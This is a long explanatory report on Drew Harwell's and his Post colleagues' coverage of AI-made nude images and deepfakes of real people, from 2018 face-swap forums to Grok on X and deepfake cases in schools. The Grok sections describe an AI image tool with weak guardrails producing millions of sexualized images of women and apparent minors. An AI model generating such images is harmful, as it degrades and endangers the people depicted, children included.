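# Drew Harwell's reporting on AI-generated nude images and deepfakes of real people

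## Who Drew Harwell is and what the reporting covers

Drew Harwell is a technology reporter at The Washington Post who has covered deepfakes since 2018. A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Harwell's reporting centers on sexual deepfakes, which put a woman's face on a pornographic performer's body or turn an ordinary photo of her into a fake nude. In 2018, making a good one took some skill and a large collection of pictures, but by the winter of 2025–26 it took only a typed request.

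The Post has published a great deal on this subject, and several of its best-known stories are by Harwell's colleagues.

### From truck engines to AI

In 2014 Harwell left the Tampa Bay Times for the Post, where he wrote for the financial desk without a fixed beat. His early stories covered sexual harassment and discrimination in Hollywood, the fake engine roar that helps sell trucks, and economic inequality at Disney World. From early 2016 he helped cover Donald Trump's businesses, family and presidency, and he contributed chapters to the book *Trump Revealed*.

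On December 11, 2017, two editors, David Cho and Zachary Goldfarb, announced that Harwell would move to covering how AI and big data were changing American business and society. Roush (2017), in *Washington Post taps Harwell to cover AI and big data*, printed the announcement on Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. The announcement doesn't mention deepfakes. The closest it comes is a line about "companies' race for our faces, voices and body sizes" and the effect on privacy. But the move was well timed, because earlier that year an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" had begun posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses, and copycats followed.

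Poynter's *Drew Harwell*, a short profile from the journalism institute, lists honors in the 2024 Gerald Loeb Awards and the 2023 SABEW Best in Business Awards, both for business journalism, and names Harwell as a finalist for the 2022 Livingston Award. Both this profile and Lawfare's *Drew Harwell* describe Harwell as part of an international reporting team that won the 2021 George Polk Award. Neither profile connects any of these honors with the deepfake stories.

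Harwell kept the job through the Post's layoffs in February 2026, but may have left in the ten months since. The Post laid off one-third of its staff on February 4, as Bauder (2026) reported for the Associated Press. It also closed its sports section and several foreign bureaus. According to Korosec and Starr (2026), in *The Washington Post is retreating from Silicon Valley when it matters most*, the team for technology, science, health and business shrank from 80 people to 33, and the technology desk alone lost 14. Those laid off included reporters who covered AI and internet culture. Korosec and Starr got the team figures from Harwell, whom they described as a Post tech reporter the day after the layoffs.

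### The terms

When Harwell first wrote about deepfakes, the word mostly meant face swaps, in which software puts one person's face on another person's body in existing footage, frame by frame. A popular early example put the actor Nicolas Cage's face on Donald Trump. A sexual face swap involves two people, the woman whose face it shows and the performer whose body it shows. The word "deepfake" now also covers pictures and videos that AI produces from scratch.

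A nudify tool, or "undress" app, is an app, website or bot that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. One of the most notorious is Clothoff, whose main web domain drew 1.98 million visits in October 2025, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. The user needs only one photo of the victim and an internet connection, not footage or technical skill. Indicator dates this ease of use to 2023, when general-purpose AI models became good enough for the job. That date seems right for the scale of the problem but a bit late for its beginning, since in October 2020 Harwell was already writing about a free service that made fake nudes from ordinary photos of women.

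An image generator is an AI model that makes or edits pictures from a written request. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has one built in. Image generators have many ordinary uses, and whether one will also make a fake nude image of a real person depends largely on its guardrails, the rules and filters a company builds into an AI product to refuse certain requests. An image generator with weak guardrails can be used as a nudify tool, and it may reach far more people than a dedicated one because they already have the app for other reasons.

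The broadest of these terms is nonconsensual intimate imagery, which means real or fake nude or sexual images of a person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. It covers both a private photo that a former partner posts out of spite and a fake from Clothoff. Officials now use nearly the same phrase. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General announced that Attorney General Nick Brown had joined a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general in demanding that xAI do more to stop Grok from generating "nonconsensual intimate images" and child sexual abuse material. Child sexual abuse material is sexual imagery of children, including AI-made images where the law covers them. The terms were still unsettled in 2018, when Harwell quoted lawyers on "nonconsensual pornography" and Google called the images it would remove from search results "involuntary synthetic pornographic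 imagery."

Many deepfakes are not intimate imagery. In September 2026, pictures of President Trump kissing a White House aide on a golf course drew millions of views. Nover and Waldvogel (2026), in *Images of Trump kissing Natalie Harp went viral. They're AI-generated fakes*, used reverse-image searches and detection tools from OpenAI and Google to show that the pictures were fake. They were deepfakes because they were made with AI and showed real people, but nobody in them was nude.

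### Harwell's stories, by date

Five pieces of work make up the core of Harwell's reporting on faked images of real people. It is not a full bibliography.

- December 2018: an investigation of fake porn videos, which ran again a week later as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019), and an interview with the actress Scarlett Johansson, whose remarks Catholic News Agency (2019) dated to December 30.
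- October 2020: a story on a nudify bot on the messaging app Telegram, which International Business Times summarized for its own readers.
- May 2021: a story on the "deepfake cheerleader mom," a Pennsylvania woman whose prosecutors backed away from their deepfake claim. The website of Nemann Law Offices carries a copy with Harwell's byline.
- June 19, 2023: Harwell (2023), in *Generative AI complicates accountability for online child sexual exploitation*, described AI-made sexual images of children and the pedophile forums where people discuss making them.
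- October 2025: a story on AI videos of dead celebrities, which InsideHook's *Unfortunately, People Are Still Using AI to Resurrect Dead Celebrities* credits to Tatum Hunter and Harwell together, and which Fortune (2025) was already citing on October 13.

The list follows the technology fairly closely, from face swaps that hobbyists made for one another, to an automated bot, to image generators, to OpenAI's video app Sora. The 2021 and 2025 stories differ a little from the rest. The first is about a deepfake that probably never existed, and the second is about fakes of dead people, whose children are the ones complaining.

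None of the five stories is mainly about students who make fake nudes of their classmates. The cheerleader case involved high-school girls, but the accused was a parent. None is mainly about app stores or legislation either, although the 2018 investigation ends with a long passage on how little the law then offered victims.

### What other Post reporters wrote

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, is the Post's most detailed account of how a large AI company came to produce sexual fakes. It was published in February 2026. Hunter contributed to it, but Harwell's name does not appear. The reporters drew on interviews with more than half a dozen former X and xAI employees, people who know Musk's thinking, and internal documents. The reporters found that xAI had asked staff to sign a waiver about working with sexual content, and that safety teams at X,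 Musk's social network, had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people.

In December 2025 xAI merged its editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account alter a photo. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok then generated about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors from Grok. X announced that it would block edits that put real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. The Post's reporters tried the app afterward and found that users in the United States could still make such images.

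These numbers do not all deserve the same weight. The 3 million figure is an outside group's estimate. The investigation's figure that Grok complied with about 90 percent of requests to undress someone is one person's estimate, based on experience working on the image generator. The figure for the size of the safety team comes from two people. Siddiqui and colleagues state these sources clearly, but others tend to leave them out when they repeat the numbers.

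Siddiqui also wrote the Post's March 16, 2026 story on Tennessee teenagers who are suing xAI, according to 512 Pixels' *Tennessee Teenagers Suing xAI After Grok Used Their Images to Make CSAM* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). The Spokesman-Review reprinted the story as *Teens allege Musk's Grok chatbot made sexual images of them as minors*. In it, a mother recalls asking the police how someone had created naked photos of her daughter, and hearing the name of a company she did not know. A much-cited Post story from November 2023 about teenagers and fake nudes is probably by Pranshu Verma, but it is easy to credit to Harwell by mistake because it appeared less than five months after the story on AI-made child abuse images.

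The layoffs broke up this group of reporters. Tiku lost her job on February 4, according to *Tiku among the Washington Post layoffs* (Roush, 2026). Hunter, who had co-written with Harwell four months earlier, was laid off the same day and was starting a newsletter about the internet, according to *Hunter, covering tech and the internet, departing Washington Post* (Roush, 2026). By September, Nover and Waldvogel had the byline on the Post's debunking of the Trump pictures.

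### Who is speaking

Harwell's stories, such as his 2018 investigation, combine what he found out himself with what other people told him. People who quote them often don't distinguish between the two.

Some of the facts come from Harwell's own first-hand reporting. One woman in the story did not know who had ordered a fake sex video of her. The Post found her by running the photos the requester had posted through a reverse-image search, which looks for where a picture first appeared online, and then interviewed her. An outsider cannot easily check this reporting because she spoke on condition of anonymity. Other facts come from people with something to gain. The creator of one deepfake site, who was also anonymous and made his money from advertising, told Harwell how many visitors the site had each day.

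The headline phrase "Everybody is a potential target" comes from Adam Dodge, then legal director of a domestic-violence shelter in California, who had been training detectives and sheriff's deputies to recognize how an abusive partner might use deepfakes. Dodge was warning about what the technology made possible, not counting victims. Danielle Citron, a law professor, called for a broader criminal statute, and Hany Farid, a computer scientist who examines manipulated images, wanted technology companies to slow down. Google, whose free software many of the deepfake tools relied on, answered that restrictions could hold back developers with good purposes. Harwell gives Farid's reply more room than Google's answer, but does not adopt anyone's proposal. He also attributes the phrase "predatory arms race" in the 2023 story to an analyst describing the pedophile forums.

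Harwell still expresses opinions in the narration. Harwell wrote in 2018 that the use of deepfakes in porn had "skyrocketed," giving a vivid example but no figure. Harwell also called the technique a "fearsome new way" for strangers to inflict shame. These judgments follow a good deal of reporting and may well be right, but they are not measurements.

Harwell's remarks outside the Post, such as those on a talk show or a personal social media account, are comments by someone who knows the subject and should be attributed to him rather than to the paper. On October 27, 2020, he discussed AI and fake nudes on the Ohio talk show All Sides with Ann Fisher, alongside a reporter from The New York Times and an editor from Android Central. The count of lost jobs in February 2026 should also be attributed to him. He was well placed to know how many people had left, and he was also describing the loss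 of his own colleagues.

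## How fake nudes are made, ordered and sold

Sexual deepfakes have gone through roughly four stages since 2018, and each new tool required less skill or less material than the one before. Harwell reported on the tools of 2018, 2020 and 2023, and has commented on the most recent, Grok.

### Face swaps to order, 2018

The 2018 investigation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, describes a man on a deepfake forum who wanted a sex video of a woman in her 40s. He posted 491 photos of her face, many from her Facebook account, and told the other members he was "willing to pay for good work." Two days later, a team of members who called themselves "creators" delivered the video, and he wrote, "Nice start!" The woman seems to sit smiling on a bed in a pink off-the-shoulder top and then begin to undress, but the body is that of a young pornographic actress.

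The Post found the woman through the requester's photos. She said she felt "violated" and wanted to tear everything off the internet, and she worried about whether her coworkers, family and friends would believe the video was fake. She was also angry and wanted to take legal action, but she had nobody to take it against. The requester didn't answer messages, and his posts and account disappeared. The video stayed up and had more than 400 views by the time of the story. That was far fewer than the 1.5 million views of one Scarlett Johansson fake, but even one viewer who knew the woman could do the damage she feared.

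Several people who made videos to order told Harwell that the going rate was about $20 a fake. Harwell doesn't report whether this requester paid, or how much. Twenty dollars is very little for two days' work by a team, so the creators were probably working partly for praise. The advertising-funded site whose owner spoke to Harwell earned a modest profit and had, by the owner's count, more than 20,000 unique viewers a day. It had a forum for personal requests and two rules, that targets had to be adults and that nobody could show them "in a negative way." At least one creator turned down personal requests because a fake could spread through a school or workplace and scar someone's life.

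Harwell explained the technology as a contest between two networks, in which one produces fakes, the other learns to distinguish them from real pictures, and each improves by competing with the other. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this design, the generative adversarial network (GAN), in 2014, and compared it to counterfeiters and the police. Harwell describes GANs correctly, but most face-swap tools of the time were not GANs. The software that spread from Reddit used autoencoders, in which two networks work together. An encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the face from them. For a face swap, the software trains one encoder on both faces and a separate decoder for each. The shared encoder learns to record features such as pose and expression, while each decoder learns to draw one particular person. When the victim's decoder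 rebuilds a frame of the performer, the result is the victim's face with the performer's expression. Some versions added an optional competing network to sharpen the picture, so Harwell's account has some basis.

The difference is why the requester needed so many photos. A decoder has to learn one woman's face from many angles, and the training starts again for each new woman. Women who appear in videos were easy targets for the same reason. One creator got thousands of images of a German makeup blogger's face from a single hair tutorial.

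### A Telegram bot that needed one photo, 2020

DeepNude, an app released on June 23, 2019, removed the need for a collection of photos of the target. Its developers had trained it on pictures of clothed and naked women, so it could process a photo of a woman who wasn't in its training data. More than 500,000 people visited its website in the first days, and the owners took it offline on June 28. They sold the license for $30,000 the next month, and other people reverse-engineered the software. By then, someone had already launched a Telegram bot that probably ran on a version of it. This history comes from *Automating Image Abuse* (Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli, 2020), a report for the Amsterdam security firm Sensity. Harwell's October 2020 story was about Sensity's discovery of the bot.

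Using the bot was much like messaging a friend. The user uploaded a photo of a woman, a remote server processed it, and the fake nude came back after a short wait, so a phone was enough. The free service watermarked the picture and made users wait in a queue. Paying removed both, and prices started at about $1.50 for a pack of 12 "coins." The bot worked only on images of women. DeepNude did use competing networks, so Harwell's 2018 explanation fits this bot better than it fits face swaps.

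Sensity counted 104,852 fake nudes that the bot's users had shared publicly in two Telegram channels by the end of July 2020. Ajder and colleagues use this count as an estimate of how many women users had targeted, and in their summary they describe it as the number of women. One woman could appear in several pictures, but the count also leaves out images that users kept private, and the researchers thought the real number of victims was much higher. A second figure for the bot's victims often appears alongside this one, but it is not in Sensity's report.

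The other figure, 680,000, is not in the report. BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea* gave it as the number of women in photos that users had uploaded, and attributed it to researchers. It may have come from a claim on the bot's website, according to InsideHook's summary of a CNET article, that over 100,000 people had used the bot to make 700,000 images. If so, it counts images rather than women, and it comes from the people selling the service. International Business Times combined the two figures and wrote that the 104,852 images came from pictures of more than 680,000 women, which would mean six or seven women per image.

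About 101,000 people belonged to the bot's channels. In a poll there, 70 percent of respondents came from Russia or other former Soviet countries. In another, 70 percent said they used the bot on private individuals, and only 16 percent named celebrities. These percentages are rough because the polls surveyed anonymous users in the bot's own channel. But the shared images the researchers examined also showed mostly private women, in photos that seemed to come from social media or private messages. A few of the targets appeared to be underage. Deepfake videos at the time mostly showed famous women, and Giorgio Patrini, Sensity's chief executive, attributed the shift to private women to the fact that the bot needed only a single photo. "Simply having an online persona makes us vulnerable to this kind of attack," Patrini told the Post.

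Telegram did not respond to Sensity before the report came out. Sensity later added that Italy's data protection authority had begun investigating Telegram. The trade on Telegram still grew, and in 2024 WIRED counted at least 50 such bots with more than four million monthly users, according to Xataka On's *Telegram's Other Big Problem Has Nothing to Do With Russia* (2024). Removing a bot doesn't necessarily shut down the business behind it, because Jarvis, in *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, found backup websites and referral networks that can keep customers coming.

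### Image generators and child sexual abuse material, 2023

By 2023 a person could make a sexual image without starting from a photo. Harwell's June 19 Post story that year, *AI-generated child sex images spawn new nightmare for the web*, is about image generators called diffusion models. Their developers trained them on billions of images from the internet, including many of real children from photo sites and personal blogs.

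Harwell reported that child-safety investigators had found thousands of AI-made images of child sexual abuse on dark-web forums. Thorn, a nonprofit child-safety group, had seen them become more common every month since the previous fall. A count published later in 2023 supports his reporting. In *'Worst nightmares' come true*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British watchdog that looks for such material, confirmed 2,978 AI images that broke UK law. It judged 2,562 of them so realistic that the law would have to treat them like real photographs.

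Many of these pictures show children who don't exist, so they are not deepfakes. But Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn's director of data science, told Harwell that people were also reusing images of known victims. The large number of fakes makes it harder to find real children. The central system for blocking abuse images recognizes only pictures already in its records, so it misses newly generated ones. Investigators trying to identify a child in danger also now have to spend time working out whether the child is real.

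It was often unclear which software people on the forums had used, but experts thought much of the material came from open-source tools such as Stable Diffusion. Stability AI, the company that runs it, replied that it bans such images, helps police with investigations and had removed explicit material from its training data. But Harwell pointed out that anyone can download the model and run it on a private computer, where the company can't enforce its ban. He contrasted this with DALL-E and Midjourney, which people could use only through channels that the companies ran and recorded.

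Justice Department officials told Harwell that child sexual abuse images are illegal even if the child is AI-generated, but they could not name a case in which anyone had been charged for making one. In 2024 the department announced the arrest of Steven Anderegg, whom it accused of making thousands of such images with AI. That October, ABC News' *AI-generated child sexual abuse images are spreading* reported that prosecutors had recently brought what was probably the first federal case over purely AI-generated imagery. The court in the Anderegg case let the production and distribution charges stand but dismissed the charge of possessing images privately at home on constitutional grounds, according to *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, an article by the law firm Traverse Legal.

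### Grok on X, December 2025 to January 2026

After xAI built Grok's image editor into X, users could make and publish a fake with one request. They replied to a woman's photo with an instruction, and Grok's public account posted the altered picture. One of the women was Maddie, a 23-year-old student who had posted a picture of herself and her boyfriend at a bar. A stranger had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and a second stranger had it replace the bikini with dental floss. Maddie and her friends reported the images to X, but she got no response. The images were still up when Bloomberg published the story, which The Star also ran as *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

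The requests multiplied after December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from then on. Three estimates of how many of Grok's images were sexual have become well known.

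- Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analyzed the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours on January 5 and 6. Oh counted about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying."
- The Times ran 525,000 images from January 1 to 7 through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.
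- The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the raw result: 12,995 were sexualized. Scaled up to the 4.6 million images that Grok made in that time, this comes to about 3 million, and it includes men and children.

The estimates are closer than they look. Averaged over the period, the Times figure is about 8,300 images an hour and the Center's is about 11,400, compared with Oh's 6,700. Some of the remaining gap exists because the Center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* mistakenly gives Oh's 6,700 as the total for the whole day, which is too low by a factor of 24.

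The Center's estimate of about 23,000 sexualized images of children is based on 101 pictures in the sample. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes in judging age from a picture would add to the uncertainty.

None of the three estimates measures how many people had agreed to the images, and AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) noted this gap in the Center's report. By January 9, a sizable part of what was visible came from adult performers asking Grok to undress their own pictures for attention, according to Indicator. But they don't seem to have been typical of the whole episode. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, and nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors, The Guardian reported. The sample is small, but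 it suggests that most of the requests were abusive.

On January 8, X limited Grok's image creation on the site to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. After the wider block on revealing clothing the following week, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis on X but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

The Post's investigation, by Siddiqui and colleagues, helps explain why Grok had so few safeguards. Besides the ignored warnings and the tiny safety team, they found that xAI had changed how it trained Grok. The company had originally told staff to skip sexual material when they labeled data, so that Grok wouldn't learn to make it. By summer 2025 that rule had changed, and one worker on the image generator heard that labeling AI nudes was fine. X's filters didn't help either, because they looked for child abuse images by matching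 pictures against a database of known ones, a weakness Harwell had described in 2023. The episode was also good for business, with average daily downloads of the Grok app rising 72 percent in the first 19 days of January compared with the same days in December.

### Did X industrialize fake porn?

Harwell's own comment, which is not a finding of the Post's investigation, was that X had "basically industrialized" fake porn.

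According to Oh, the other top five sites for such images averaged 79 new ones an hour. Bloomberg's wording doesn't make clear whether that means 79 each or 79 together. Grok was producing about 17 times as many as all five combined if it means 79 each, and about 85 times as many if it means 79 together. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes before it closed in 2025, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak. Grok produced more images than that within hours, though a video takes more work than a still picture.

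However, an industry already existed. *'Nudify' apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring* (Murphy, 2023) reported that such services had 24 million visitors in September 2023 and that some charged $9.99 a month. The San Francisco City Attorney (2024) sued the operators of a group of nudify sites that had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. Indicator counted over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, two months before Grok's editor came to X. The newest and broadest survey, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), found 181 sites that together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. These counts show that the market was very large before Grok and didn't go away afterward. They don't show whether it is growing, because they cover different sites and some are of visits and others of visitors.

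It also works like an ordinary online business. Most of the surveyed sites give away a few images and then charge for more, often as little as $1 each. Some pay commission to people who send them customers. Many display the logos of familiar payment companies but route the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes the payments harder for banks to oversee. Of 163 sites that people in the UK could open, only two checked that users were adults.

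These sites usually show the picture only to the customer, so Oh's figure of 79 an hour probably misses most of what they make. Even at 79 an hour for each of the five sites, the total would be about 285,000 images a month, while the most popular site in the 2026 survey alone had 9 million monthly visitors. Grok very probably published more fakes than the rest of the market, but it's impossible to say whether it made more, because nobody has released a count of the private images.

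"Porn" is the less accurate part of Harwell's phrase. Grok usually refused to make fully nude pictures but complied with requests for revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Many of the millions of images therefore show women in bikinis or underwear. Such images can still be degrading, and some of the pictures were much worse, but they differ from what the 2018 forum and the Telegram bot supplied. Harwell's comment is right about the scale of the abuse and how public it became, but it overstates X's role in creating the industry, which other people had built and were already making money from.

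| | Face swap to order, 2018 | Telegram bot, 2020 | Image generators, 2023 | Grok on X, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Hundreds of photos and an existing sex video | One photo | A written description, sometimes images of real victims | One photo and a typed request |
| What comes out | A fake sex video | A fake nude photo | Realistic images of child sexual abuse | Mostly pictures in revealing clothing |
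| Who can do it | Skilled hobbyists, or anyone who orders from them | Anyone with a phone and Telegram | Anyone able to run the software | Anyone with an X account; paying users from January 8 |
| Cost | About $20 | Free, or from about $1.50 without the watermark | Open-source software is free | Free at first, then a subscription |
| Who sees it | Forum members and visitors to porn sites | The user, and channel members if shared | Members of dark-web forums | Potentially anyone on X, including the victim |

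## What victims say, and what happened in school cases

### The women in the 2018 stories

The anonymous woman in the commissioned video was afraid that people she knew would believe it. Scarlett Johansson told Harwell that viewers assume the sex videos of her are fake, a protection that unknown women don't have. But someone had posted the fake with 1.5 million views as real "leaked" footage, and some of those viewers may well have believed it. Johansson called trying to protect yourself from the internet "basically a lost cause" in the 2018 investigation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, and she thought legal action was useless.

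The deepfake of Anita Sarkeesian, a feminist critic of pop culture and video games, was a punishment for her opinions. It had about 30,000 views on Pornhub, far fewer than Johansson's. Forum users passed around Sarkeesian's contact details, said they were excited to confront her with the video, and traded advice on making it impossible to remove. "She attacked us first," one wrote. Sarkeesian told Harwell that men use deepfakes as a weapon "to silence women, degrade women, show power over women." She also warned that a fake could hurt the job prospects, relationships and mental health of a woman with no public profile.

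Rana Ayyub, an investigative journalist in India, described the most severe effects. In April 2018 a source alerted her to a sex video with her face on a young woman's body. It was spreading by the thousands on Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp, sometimes alongside rape threats or her home address. Ayyub had faced online harassment for years, but when she saw the video she threw up, then cried for days and went to the hospital with anxiety. She called it "a lot more intimidating than a physical threat." When she went to the police, she said, the officers smiled while watching the video and would not take down her complaint. Harwell's story includes only her account of that visit.

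### The "deepfake cheerleader mom"

Ayyub could not get the police to act on a real deepfake, but less than three years later, police and prosecutors in Pennsylvania took action over a deepfake that probably never existed.

At a press conference on March 15, 2021, Matthew Weintraub, the district attorney of Bucks County, accused a local mother, Raffaela Spone, then 50, of using AI to fabricate images of girls on her daughter's cheerleading squad. He said she wanted to harass the girls and get them thrown off the team. The pictures and videos supposedly showed them naked, drinking or vaping. Weintraub told reporters that anyone with a smartphone could do the same by downloading an app.

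Police had solid evidence linking Spone to anonymous texts that parents received about their daughters in the summer of 2020, with photos and videos attached. They traced the texts to an app that hides the sender's number, then to an internet address at Spone's home, and then to her phone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks County woman heading to trial for cyber harassment*. The evidence for the deepfake claim was much weaker. The officer who wrote that a deepfake program had produced the vaping video later said he had relied on his "naked eye" and testified that he had no training in spotting deepfakes, Gizmodo reported.

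The story still spread around the world. *Good Morning America* broadcast the vaping video with the label "DEEP FAKE," and most major news organizations, including the Post, covered the charges. Spone later counted more than 6,000 articles linking her to the allegation. Henry Ajder, who had co-written Sensity's report on the Telegram bot, was one of the few people who publicly doubted it. Four days after the press conference, he pointed out on Twitter that the girl's hand, the vape pen and a cloud of vapor all pass in front of her face, and that her face moves out of the frame. Face-swap software had trouble with both because it has to redraw the face in every frame.

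Harwell had been asking prosecutors since March for any video or images they had entered as evidence, but they always declined, so he worked from the clip that had aired on television. The Post showed it to three digital-forensics experts, who said it was "highly unlikely" to be a deepfake and looked "blatantly authentic." They also said its poor quality and the lack of other evidence ruled out a firm conclusion. Spone's lawyer, Robert Birch, said neither he nor his client had seen any of the supposed deepfake videos.

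At a hearing in May 2021, prosecutors backed down from their claim that the video was fake. Harwell's story for The Washington Post quotes their statement that police were "at this point unable to confirm the video evidence was falsified." They did not concede that the video was real, and they still alleged that someone had "manipulated" one still image to make a girl "falsely appear to be unclothed in a public place." The judge sent Spone to trial for harassment and cyber harassment.

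Prosecutors had also given up the claim about altered photos by the time the trial opened in March 2022. They dropped the cyber-harassment charges the day before, then told the jury that the state "isn't alleging that there was a deepfake here," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks cheerleading mom goes on trial for allegedly harassing her daughter's rivals*. Spone turned down an offer that would have erased her record after six months. The jury found her guilty of three misdemeanor counts of harassment over the texts, but nobody ever showed that she had made a deepfake. She received three years' probation. By 2023 she was appealing the conviction and suing Weintraub, the officers and one of the families for defamation.

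### The liar's dividend

Harwell used the case to explain the "liar's dividend," a term the law professors Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney coined in 2018 for the advantage people gain when they can dismiss real footage of themselves as fake. This can work even if nobody makes a deepfake, as long as the public knows deepfakes exist and can't easily rule one out. Hany Farid told the Post that the vaping video "may very well be an interesting case of 'That's not me, that's a deepfake.'" In an affidavit that supports his suspicion, a teammate of the girl swore that she had been in the room when a friend filmed the video.

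Lawyers have tried the same argument in court, with less success. Gizmodo describes a January 6 defendant whose lawyers suggested that footage of him jumping a barricade at the Capitol with a holstered weapon was a deepfake. The jury convicted him. A lawyer for Elon Musk cast similar doubt on a well-known 2016 interview, and the judge called the tactic "deeply troubling." In these cases, the person in the footage was trying to avoid responsibility for what it showed. The cheerleader case was stranger because the claim of fakery also led to Spone being accused of making the fake. She received death threats, and Birch said her reputation was "less than mud."

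Ajder criticized the coverage, telling Harwell that the case "showed a real pile-on for a juicy story" and that reporters hadn't thought critically about the claim. The coverage may also have misled people about how easy and common such attacks were. The criticism applies to the Post, which Harwell's story names among the outlets that covered the charges, but the story doesn't revisit what the Post had published in March. Others had doubted the video before Harwell. He added that prosecutors had refused to show their evidence, and he included the opinions of three more experts.

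### Westfield, New Jersey, 2023

Weintraub's remark about downloading an app was a wild exaggeration for a video like that one in 2021, but two years later it fairly described what a teenager could do with a classmate's photo. Harwell doesn't appear to have written about either of the two school cases below, which other reporters covered.

Fox News' *New Jersey student reportedly subject of AI-generated nude photos speaks out* summarized The Wall Street Journal's account of the early events at Westfield High School. On October 16, 2023, girls noticed sophomore boys whispering and acting strangely. A few days later, one boy admitted to some of the girls that at least one student had used an AI website to turn photos from social media into fake nudes. In a later lawsuit, one of the girls identified the site as Clothoff.

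Francesca Mani, then 14, told 60 Minutes that her school called her and the other targeted girls to the principal's office over the loudspeaker but took the boys out of class privately. When she left the office, she saw boys laughing at some of the other girls, who were in tears. She decided then that she "should be mad, because this is unacceptable," she said in CBS News' *AI was used to turn a teen's photo into a nude image*.

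That afternoon the principal told parents that the school believed any images "have been deleted and are not being circulated." Mani's mother, Dorota, didn't see how the school could know that, since anyone could have taken a screenshot. It isn't clear how many girls the boys had targeted. In *Officials*, Yané (2023) reported for the local station News 12 that the school or police had identified seven, including Mani, who thought there might be more than 30. *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (Singer, 2024) reports that the district provided group counseling to the sophomore class. The district later added AI to its harassment policy. Dorota Mani filed a police report, but a year later no one had been charged.

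Mani never saw the picture of herself. She told CBS that the girls "just have to live with knowing that maybe an image is floating" around the internet. Ayyub, by contrast, knew exactly what the video showed and how far it had spread.

### Radnor, Pennsylvania, from December 2025

At Radnor High School, near Philadelphia, the uncertainty was even greater because no adult investigating the case ever found the videos. In early December 2025, boys told five freshman girls that a male classmate had made sexual videos of them. *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* (Cole, 2026), published by 404 Media, gives the most detailed account of the boy's side. It quotes Snapchat messages in which he told friends that he had spent $250 on an app and that it was "worth every penny." He got the app, Movely, from Apple's App Store. The girls' parents say he had been showing the videos at lunch tables for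 weeks.

The parents emailed the school the next morning and asked for an investigation. The male assistant principal then interviewed girls one-on-one, although parents said they had asked the school to contact them first. One girl called her mother in tears, and her words became the headline of O'Halloran's (2026) local account, *Mom, they think I'm lying*. Another mother told the Inquirer that the principal had called it the boys' word against her daughter's. The school said it could not search students' phones. It contacted the police and child welfare authorities the same day, and it offered the girls counseling, quiet rooms and permission to leave class early to avoid the boys.

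The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates* (2026) gives the fullest account of the investigation. Parents said the police told them that the boy admitted making videos of the girls dancing in thong bikinis. The parents thought the videos were worse than he had admitted, since one girl had heard that hers was nude and sexually explicit. He had deleted the app, and the videos were not on his phone. The police could have checked with the app company or social media companies, but they told parents that they had not subpoenaed any of them.

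The official statements then contradicted each other. On January 16 the district told families that a student had used an app to make classmates' photos "appear to move and dance," and that no evidence shared with the police showed "anything inappropriate." A week later the police said they had charged a juvenile with harassment after investigating possible "non-consensual sexualized imagery of numerous juveniles." The district replied that the police had helped write the January 16 message. The police chief declined to comment.

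In the nearby Council Rock district, boys told a middle-school principal about fake nudes of classmates in March 2025, and parents say the school waited five days to call the police. But investigators did subpoena Snapchat, which helped them obtain images and learn that a second boy was involved. Both boys were charged with distributing sexually explicit material. Parents put the number of victims at 11. The same Bucks County prosecutors' office had charged Spone, and officials in her case said the video was a deepfake without having an expert examine it. In Radnor, officials played down a set of deepfakes without ever recovering the files. Early forensic work would have helped in both the Spone and Radnor cases.

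The Radnor district has since banned using AI to create or share "sexualized, indecent, demeaning or intimate content involving another person," and says it will consider who should be in the room when staff interview a student. It also claims authority over off-campus conduct that seriously disrupts school. Parents had objected to being told that the incident was "off campus," and said the district should have opened an investigation under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. Audrey Greenberg, whose daughter was one of the five, welcomed the changes but said they would not prevent another poor response, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor school district is looking to enlist outside experts* (2026).

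### How common this is

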